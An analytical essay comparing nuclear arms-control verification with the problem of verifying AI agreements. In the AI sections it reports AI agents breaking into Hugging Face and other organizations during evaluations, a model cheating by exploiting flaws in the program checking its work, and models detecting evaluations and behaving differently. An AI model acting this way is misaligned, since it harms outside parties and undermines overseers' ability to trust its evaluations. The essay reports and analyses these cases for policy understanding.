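Under New START, each side declared twice a year how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had, of what type and where. Every missile and bomber carried its own identification number, and the parties notified each other when they moved or eliminated one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 1,800 such notifications in the first year.

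Each side could then check the declarations with 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites without them. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one visit under the new treaty could accomplish what had taken two under the old. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that inspectors had only 35 sites to cover, all in Russia, compared with 70 across four former Soviet republics under START I.

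*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads at a missile base. The inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts exposed its front section, with a cover over the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the number with the declaration. Every reentry vehicle counted as a warhead, so they had no need for a radiation detector unless they wanted to check the hosts' claim that an object was not nuclear. Russian inspectors still objected to the hard covers on the American Trident missile, because they suspected that it could carry more than the eight warheads declared.

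If a state overloads a fraction p of its missiles and inspectors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If one missile in ten is overloaded, inspectors who check ten missiles a year have about a 65 percent chance of finding one in the first year and about an 88 percent chance over two years. If only one in a hundred is overloaded, their chance in a year is less than 10 percent. These figures assume that the host cannot unload a missile after hearing which base the inspectors have chosen. The quotas therefore gave good protection against large-scale cheating but little against a few extra warheads, a weakness that was tolerable between arsenals of that size.

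### The warheads that nobody checked

New START inspectors never entered the sites where the two countries stored warheads, and the treaty did not cover short-range weapons. Morić and Korda estimate that the United States has about 200 of these and Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Russia says it keeps them in central storage, away from their launchers, but no foreign government can inspect the sites to confirm this. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that attempts to limit weapons with ranges under 500 kilometers failed partly because nobody could verify whether an aircraft was carrying nuclear or conventional bombs.

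To count stored warheads, inspectors would have to go into the bunkers and confirm that the objects there were warheads. Every modern warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both emit neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few meters away. The other materials in the warhead absorb and scatter some of this radiation, so a detailed measurement may reveal how the weapon is built. A crude measurement may not distinguish a warhead from a dummy packed with some other radioactive material.

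Mayhew and colleagues describe two ways to verify a warhead while measuring less. Inspectors can check whether a few quantities, such as the rate at which neutrons emerge, fall within agreed ranges. Narrow ranges reveal design details, but wide ones make it easier to pass off a fake. Alternatively, inspectors can compare each object with a reference warhead and learn only whether the two match. They then need another reason to believe the reference is genuine, such as having picked it at random from deployed weapons. Both methods use an information barrier, usually electronics and software, that hides the raw data and shows only the result. The host will want to be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspectors will want to be sure that the host has not rigged it. American, Russian and international experts worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and scientists have continued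 since then, but no government has yet used such a system in a treaty.

Telling warheads from decoys matters most when states dismantle warheads. Under a ceiling, as Morić and Korda observe, a state has little reason to pass off a decoy as a warhead, since the decoy would count toward its limit. But a state that has promised to destroy a thousand warheads has a strong incentive to offer dummies.

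### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded in kind. In September 2025 Moscow offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not respond. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called for a new agreement instead. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely.

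The loss fits a longer decline. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues analyzed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research center on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. These counts are rough because they give a minor regional accord the same weight as a global treaty, and they include SALT among the inspected agreements although the parties checked it only from a distance. Still, classification probably doesn't explain a decade without new verified agreements.

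*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, uses the same database to score how intensively states verified 31 agreements, on a scale from 0 to 100. START I scores highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores 19. The weights are a matter of judgment, but the ranking suggests how unusual the American-Soviet treaties were. Miars and colleagues attribute this to political symmetry, since each superpower had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them.

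Morić and Korda think that satellites could take over much of the inspectors' work. Under their proposal, each side would keep to New START's limits and resume exchanging data. An observing state would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed overhead. The host could also paint codes on its bombers and remove a missile's nose cone so that the observing state could count the reentry vehicles. Loading a large missile into a silo takes about 12 hours and a lot of heavy equipment, so satellites that passed more often than that would have a fair chance of photographing the loading. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could offer such evidence on its own initiative, without a treaty.

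Morić and Korda cite a State Department assessment as evidence that remote monitoring works. In January 2025 the department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it said in the same assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Satellites and other intelligence were good enough to rule out a large buildup but could not show whether a small one had occurred, which is roughly what the inspections had achieved. This was not a demanding test, because nobody believes that Russia was trying to hide a large buildup. Satellites would still be unable to tell a warhead from a decoy, and the plan requires a government that has turned inspectors away to agree to open its silos on request.

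### A terabyte in thirteen minutes

Nuclear verification could leave so much unseen because the objects it did cover were large, slow to build and hard to move. Model weights are none of these. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte. The file is then 10<sup>12</sup> bytes long, or one terabyte, and fits on a drive that anyone can buy. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second will transmit it in

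10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Models of this size already circulate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put one called Kimi K2 on the internet for anyone to download in July 2025.

A model's weights can leave a data center by cable, encrypted, split into pieces and hidden in the heavy traffic of normal operations, so inspectors at the gate would not see them go. The copy is as good as the original, and making it uses up nothing that an observer could later find missing.

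Weights are easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. A computer can reduce any file to a short string of characters, called a cryptographic hash, which in practice no other file will share. If a developer declares a model's hash, an inspector can have trusted equipment compute the hash of a file and compare the two, without reading the parameters. Nuclear inspectors have wanted a similar method for decades. But changing even one number in the file changes the hash completely, so a slightly modified copy will not match. A match also identifies only the file the developer chose to present.

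A count of a model's copies therefore means little. New START inspectors could compare a declared number of missiles with the silos and submarines able to hold them. If a company declares twelve copies of a model, an inspector can confirm that those twelve exist but cannot rule out a thirteenth stored on a drive elsewhere.

Deletion poses the same difficulty. When a state eliminated a heavy bomber under New START, it cut up the fuselage and left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. Any replacement would have had to come from a factory that the other side was watching. An inspector can watch a technician erase or shred a drive, but the model may still exist as copies on other drives.

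Nuclear inspectors have previously had to establish that nothing was left. In the 1990s South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency go anywhere at any time to check that its declaration was complete. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the agency reconstructed the program's past activities. This was possible because making a bomb consumes material and leaves traces in plants and records. Good records might also show inspectors when a developer trained a model and on which machines. But they would show how many times the model had been copied only if the developer had logged every copy and nobody had tampered with the logs.

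Perkovich comes to a similar conclusion about cyber weapons, which are also code. He believes states cannot verifiably limit them and can at most agree to leave certain targets alone or keep malicious software from spreading.

### Theft and release

A government usually knows how many warheads it has, but an AI developer may not know how many copies of its model exist, because someone may have stolen one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. They defined five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker. The highest is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They concluded that developers could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national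 security agencies to do so. They also recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which would at least let developers know how many copies they had made themselves.

Some developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. This makes a large file slow to steal. If the outgoing connection carries only 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, which is the kind of attacker that matters for an agreement between rival powers.

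A rival may not need to copy a model's weights to gain some of its abilities. It can instead train its own model on the other model's answers, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. An inspector who searched a rival's computers for the original weights would not detect distillation.

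Theft makes it harder to tell whether a state has broken an agreement on mutual restraint. If a state has agreed not to run a certain model and an inspector finds it running on its territory, the state may have cheated, or a criminal group may have stolen the weights and installed them. A state that has given a copy to an ally can also claim that thieves took it.

Counting copies becomes pointless once a developer publishes a model's weights, because strangers may make thousands of copies within a day. Taking down the original page does not remove those copies. Even a limited release can end this way. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. An agreement that restricts who may possess a model therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes the weights. How long the agreement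 remains useful depends partly on how quickly openly available models catch up with the restricted ones.

### Copies that run

A copy of a model stored on a drive does nothing until someone loads it into chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s to hold its weights, and somewhat more to do useful work. An owner with 10,000 H100s can store as many copies as it likes but can run fewer than 800 at once.

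Even that overstates the importance of copies, since one running copy can serve many users at the same time. A better measure is how much text all of them together can produce. For each token, a word or part of a word, a model performs about two operations per parameter, so

maximum tokens per second = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ operations per token.

With one-byte numbers, an H100 performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token needs 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so each chip can produce at most about 1,000 tokens a second, and 10,000 chips at most about 10 million. Running more copies of the model on the same chips does not raise this limit. The limit is higher for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion, which raises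 the limit roughly thirtyfold. An observer who has counted the chips therefore also needs to know which model they run to calculate the limit.

Chips are to model weights roughly what launchers are to warheads. Cold War negotiators could leave stored warheads aside because a warhead without a missile was no use in a surprise attack, and an AI agreement could leave stored copies aside because a model can't run without chips. The comparison is weakest on timing. The Federation of American Scientists expects that the United States would need many months to put additional warheads on its submarines, since each submarine has to return to port. A data center can switch models in minutes. Every suitable chip is in effect a launcher on permanent alert, including the many used for commercial work, so a limit on running capacity would have to cover all of them.

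Such a limit would also help only against dangers that grow with the number of copies. To run a hundred thousand AI researchers around the clock, or a cyber campaign against thousands of targets at once, a state would need so many chips that a rival might be able to detect them. But if a single copy could help design a biological weapon, two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be enough to run that copy.

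## Detecting nuclear tests and measuring AI capability

Limiting how many copies of a model can run gives little protection if a single copy is dangerous enough, so a rival needs to know what the model can do. Nuclear powers similarly needed to know what each other's warheads could do, and they learned part of this from test explosions. A government that develops a new warhead usually wants to explode one before relying on the design, and other countries can record the explosion from thousands of kilometers away.

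### Signals from an explosion

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. It produces strong compression waves, which reach distant seismometers first, and comparatively weak surface waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger surface waves. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake. They also estimate how deep the event was, because most earthquakes start deeper than anyone can dig.

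The size of the signal indicates the yield, the energy of the explosion expressed as a quantity of TNT. For a test of a kiloton or more in hard rock, a common approximation is

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons).

North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies a yield of about 160 kilotons. If the local rock makes the magnitude 0.2 higher or lower than the formula assumes, the estimate changes by a factor of nearly two. Most published estimates lie between 100 and 250 kilotons.

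Underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, where sound can cross a whole ocean. Infrasound detectors pick up the very low-frequency pressure waves from explosions in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. Only these can prove that an explosion was nuclear, since chemical explosives shake the ground in much the same way. After an underground test, the evidence is usually xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with rock and can seep out through cracks.

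The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The organization set up to verify it, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of all four kinds of sensor. The CTBTO (2026) said in a February 17 statement that 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified. In a February 6 statement, the CTBTO (2026) said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

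The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. A station in Canada found xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. No station found any after the 2009 test, and in 2013 the gas reached a station in Japan only after 55 days. North Korea announced its tests, so this record is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of how it would perform against a state trying to hide its tests.

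Experts can also disagree about what they have recorded. Three weeks after the 2017 test, Chinese seismologists reported a "suspected explosion" of magnitude 3.4 in North Korea, while a South Korean official thought it was a natural earthquake. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reports that the CTBTO's head agreed with the South Korean official, because the tremor resembled a collapse that had followed the test. The Chinese agency later accepted that it was natural.

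### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s seismologists had far fewer instruments than they do now and often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore would not agree to ban all tests unless it could inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering three, as Mark Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Khrushchev believed American negotiators had told his side that about three would be enough, but President Kennedy denied this.

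Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose that 50 tremors a year remained unexplained, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven would have had a 55 percent chance. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, improving both figures. Whether 28 percent was enough to deter cheating depended on how much the cheater valued a few secret tests, which seismologists could not determine. Moscow also had to consider what else the inspectors might see.

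The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work, and they gave up on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that summer prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Mayhew and colleagues note that each side relied on its own national technical means to verify compliance. Both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

American opponents of a complete ban also argued that a state could muffle a test. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that a state could do this by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, where the blast would push less sharply on the surrounding rock. Latter thought this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. When American scientists tried it in a salt dome in Mississippi in 1966, it weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

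To hide a one-kiloton test in salt, a state would need a cavity roughly 50 meters across. It would have to remove about 65,000 cubic meters of salt without attracting attention, then keep the xenon from leaking out. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so a five-kiloton test would need a cavity about 85 meters across.

Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how both camps used this uncertainty. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheater and insisted that any possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling was and how much a state would lose if others caught it. Both camps made technical claims, but neither's standard of proof followed from the science. Daley expects the same contest over limits on AI, because an opponent can present every imaginable evasion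 as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

Daley suggests that rivals test their methods together before they start negotiating. Starting in 1976, a group of seismologists from both blocs spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban network. He concedes that AI moves too fast for a process that long.

### Weapons that need no test

A country can build a nuclear bomb without testing it, so the absence of a test explosion does not show that the country has no bomb. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never been tested as a complete weapon because its builders trusted its simple design, which fired one piece of uranium into another. South Africa later built six bombs of a similar type without a full nuclear test.

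A test ban mainly hinders the development of more complicated weapons, such as small thermonuclear warheads. States with enough data from past tests can keep existing designs working without new explosions. The United States combines supercomputer simulations with experiments that blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The United States has conducted well over a thousand tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from each further test than American designers would.

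### The tremor of June 22, 2020

Accusations of secret testing have therefore centered on explosions too small for the network to identify. After American officials accused Russia of such tests in 2019, a group of senior figures advising the CTBTO (2019) replied that all signatories understood the treaty to forbid nuclear explosions of any size. In November 2025 Donald Trump said on television that both Russia and China were testing in secret. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a test on June 22, 2020.

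The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. NPR reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors for nuclear tests, said the proportions of the waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he thought a natural cause was still possible. China denies the accusation.

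On February 6 the CTBTO said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time in question. Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below its threshold, and could not determine their cause from this data alone. Its coordinates for the events are about 60 kilometers apart. Locations based on such weak signals are very uncertain, but two events that far apart do not fit easily with the single explosion Yeaw described. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test below the network's threshold, a test its analysts missed, or no test.

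Yeaw also said that China had used decoupling. Dando told NPR that a signal of this size would normally correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, but that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. With decoupling, the same faint tremor could therefore be a kiloton test or a small earthquake. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously because of recent construction at Lop Nur and because Washington may have secret intelligence. Yeaw would not say whether it did, and the public evidence does not prove the charge.

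The American government has since tried to improve its instruments. On September 30 it set off chemical explosives underground to study how to detect small nuclear tests, according to the Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Washington had also raised its doubts with Beijing in quiet talks.

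An inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, while radioactive gas was still present. The test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed one in Namibia in November 2026, the CTBTO's head told the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Russia sent experts and hosts 32 of the network's facilities, although it withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

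### Evaluations in place of explosions

The closest equivalent to a nuclear test in AI is an evaluation, which is a scored set of tasks. A foreign government can't detect an evaluation from outside or run one without access to the model. The score depends on how well the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues raised a language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each one. Giving a model tools, more time or further training can have similar effects. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something. A rival worried about hidden capability has more need for evidence that a model cannot do something, but a low score may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough.

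METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to express general ability as a single number. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and then records how often the model completes each one. In simplified form, it fits a curve

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success declines on longer tasks, and h is the "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

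In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks its work. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, even though METR could run the model itself. By comparison, seismologists in other countries could estimate the yield of North Korea's largest nuclear test to within a factor of about two and a half.

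*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), attributes the success of nuclear verification to physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see no equivalent for AI. They consider mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. METR's three figures support their view, because better instruments would not have resolved the disagreement about what to count as success.

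Models can also sometimes detect an evaluation and behave differently as a result. Many proposals would limit training compute instead of capability, partly because capability is hard to measure.

### Capability that outsiders have not seen

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

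Mathematics is unusual in that outsiders can verify a proof without access to the model that produced it, so the manuscripts are evidence of ability, at least where the proofs are correct. But outsiders had this evidence because OpenAI chose to publish it, whereas a state that tests a bomb underground cannot choose whether the explosion produces seismic waves. Outsiders also could not see how many attempts had failed or what else the model could do.

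Outsiders also depend on developers to tell them what has gone wrong inside AI systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Detailed reports followed on August 26. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during evaluations that went back to April.

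For comparison, the test-ban network sends member states a first automatic analysis within about two hours of an event. The developers were not necessarily hiding anything during these delays, since OpenAI itself needed a week to connect the attack with its agents. But a government can't report a violation to a rival if the company responsible hasn't noticed it. There may also be more cases that the public doesn't know about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

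### Testing a rival's released models

Observers of AI have one advantage that nuclear powers never had. Anyone can pay to use most released AI models and can download those with published weights, whereas no government could buy a rival's warhead and take it apart. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government office, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running them on its own servers, without needing a treaty or an inspector in China. A government that has a model's weights can also train it further to find out how much more it could do.

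If a developer offers only paid access, it can refuse certain requests and close suspicious accounts, so a rival may see less than the model's full ability. The developer also has the model before its rivals do. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, by Apollo Research (2026), argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it was seeking the access it recommended, but the timing of the attack supports its argument. A rival can use the released model to establish the minimum ability the developer had some months earlier, and this delay matters most when progress is fast.

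### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. These evaluators could examine models before release and question the people who build them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object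 to redactions. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, both limited in time and purpose.

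| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; may publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
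| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's program gives evaluators much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently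 fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. As a safeguard, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn where evidence is missing.

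The companies choose their evaluators, some of which are also their business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with a laboratory should do this work.

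A rival government would have stronger reasons for doubt. It would have to believe that the company had shown the evaluators every relevant model and that the evaluators' government had not influenced what they published. It would also learn little from the current programs about compliance with a capability limit, because most of them examine whether models behave as intended. It could not easily send its own inspectors either. Anthropic does not share the architecture of its models even with METR, a nonprofit it selected, and would be unlikely to show it to inspectors from China, so an evaluation under a treaty would need some way to keep the model confidential.

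## Accounting for fissile material and for AI chips

The control of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs, is the precedent for limiting AI chips instead of AI capability. International inspectors have kept accounts of both materials for more than half a century.

### Why the planners of 1946 chose the material

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. Uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a bomb to work. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors need 3 to 5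 percent uranium-235, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel.

Both routes to a bomb start with uranium and pass through specialized plants, whereas any industrial country can obtain explosives, electronics and machine tools. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, based its plan on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can start a chain reaction. An international authority that controlled uranium from the mine onward would therefore control every route to a bomb.

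The panel rejected the simpler idea of letting governments run their own plants under inspection. Inspectors would have had to judge whether a government was misusing a lawful plant, usually while knowing less than the government's engineers. Under the panel's plan, the authority would own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Anyone else's enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to tell a civilian plant from a military one.

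Governments never accepted international ownership. Governments and companies run the plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check their accounts. This is much like the arrangement the panel had warned against.

### How inspectors keep the accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Each plant keeps records of what it receives and ships. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors calculate

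material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock.

If the records are right and nobody has taken anything, the result should be close to zero. Inspectors test the records by weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether someone has opened a container, and cameras show whether someone has moved it. While the seals and cameras remain intact, the agency has what it calls "continuity of knowledge", and inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

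The agency judges losses against a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into a bomb within weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it allows a year.

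### One percent of eight tonnes

Inspectors can count the fuel at an ordinary power station because it arrives and leaves in assemblies with serial numbers. In a reprocessing plant, dissolved plutonium flows through pipes and tanks, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error in measuring that flow would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

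The amount a state could take without being caught is larger still. If the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms and inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kilograms. A loss must be twice that, 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. A monthly balance covers only 667 kilograms of plutonium, which lowers the loss detectable with the same probability to about 22 kilograms. But a state could take a few kilograms each month, and an instrument that always reads slightly high would repeat its error every time. Agency inspectors therefore also watch how the plant operates.

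In 2003 Japan reported that its older plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over roughly 25 years, about 3 percent of the total. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium lost in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much the used fuel had contained.

The nuclear powers have done no better with their own stocks. In 1996 the American government published a history of its plutonium production that listed 2.8 of about 111 tonnes as an unexplained inventory difference, equal to 350 significant quantities. A gap that size matters little to a country with thousands of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union never opened their military stocks to this kind of accounting, which mainly restrained states that had renounced nuclear weapons. If rival AI powers kept accounts of each other's chips, they would be attempting something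 the nuclear rivals did not do with plutonium.

### Iran's uranium after June 2025

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent enrichment, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gives a similar estimate, warning that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs.

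Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran barred inspectors from those plants. For a few months it still admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, including a research reactor in Tehran. By the summer of 2026 it was giving them no access to any nuclear facility, according to a statement on the British government's website, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran resolution to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026). In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council.

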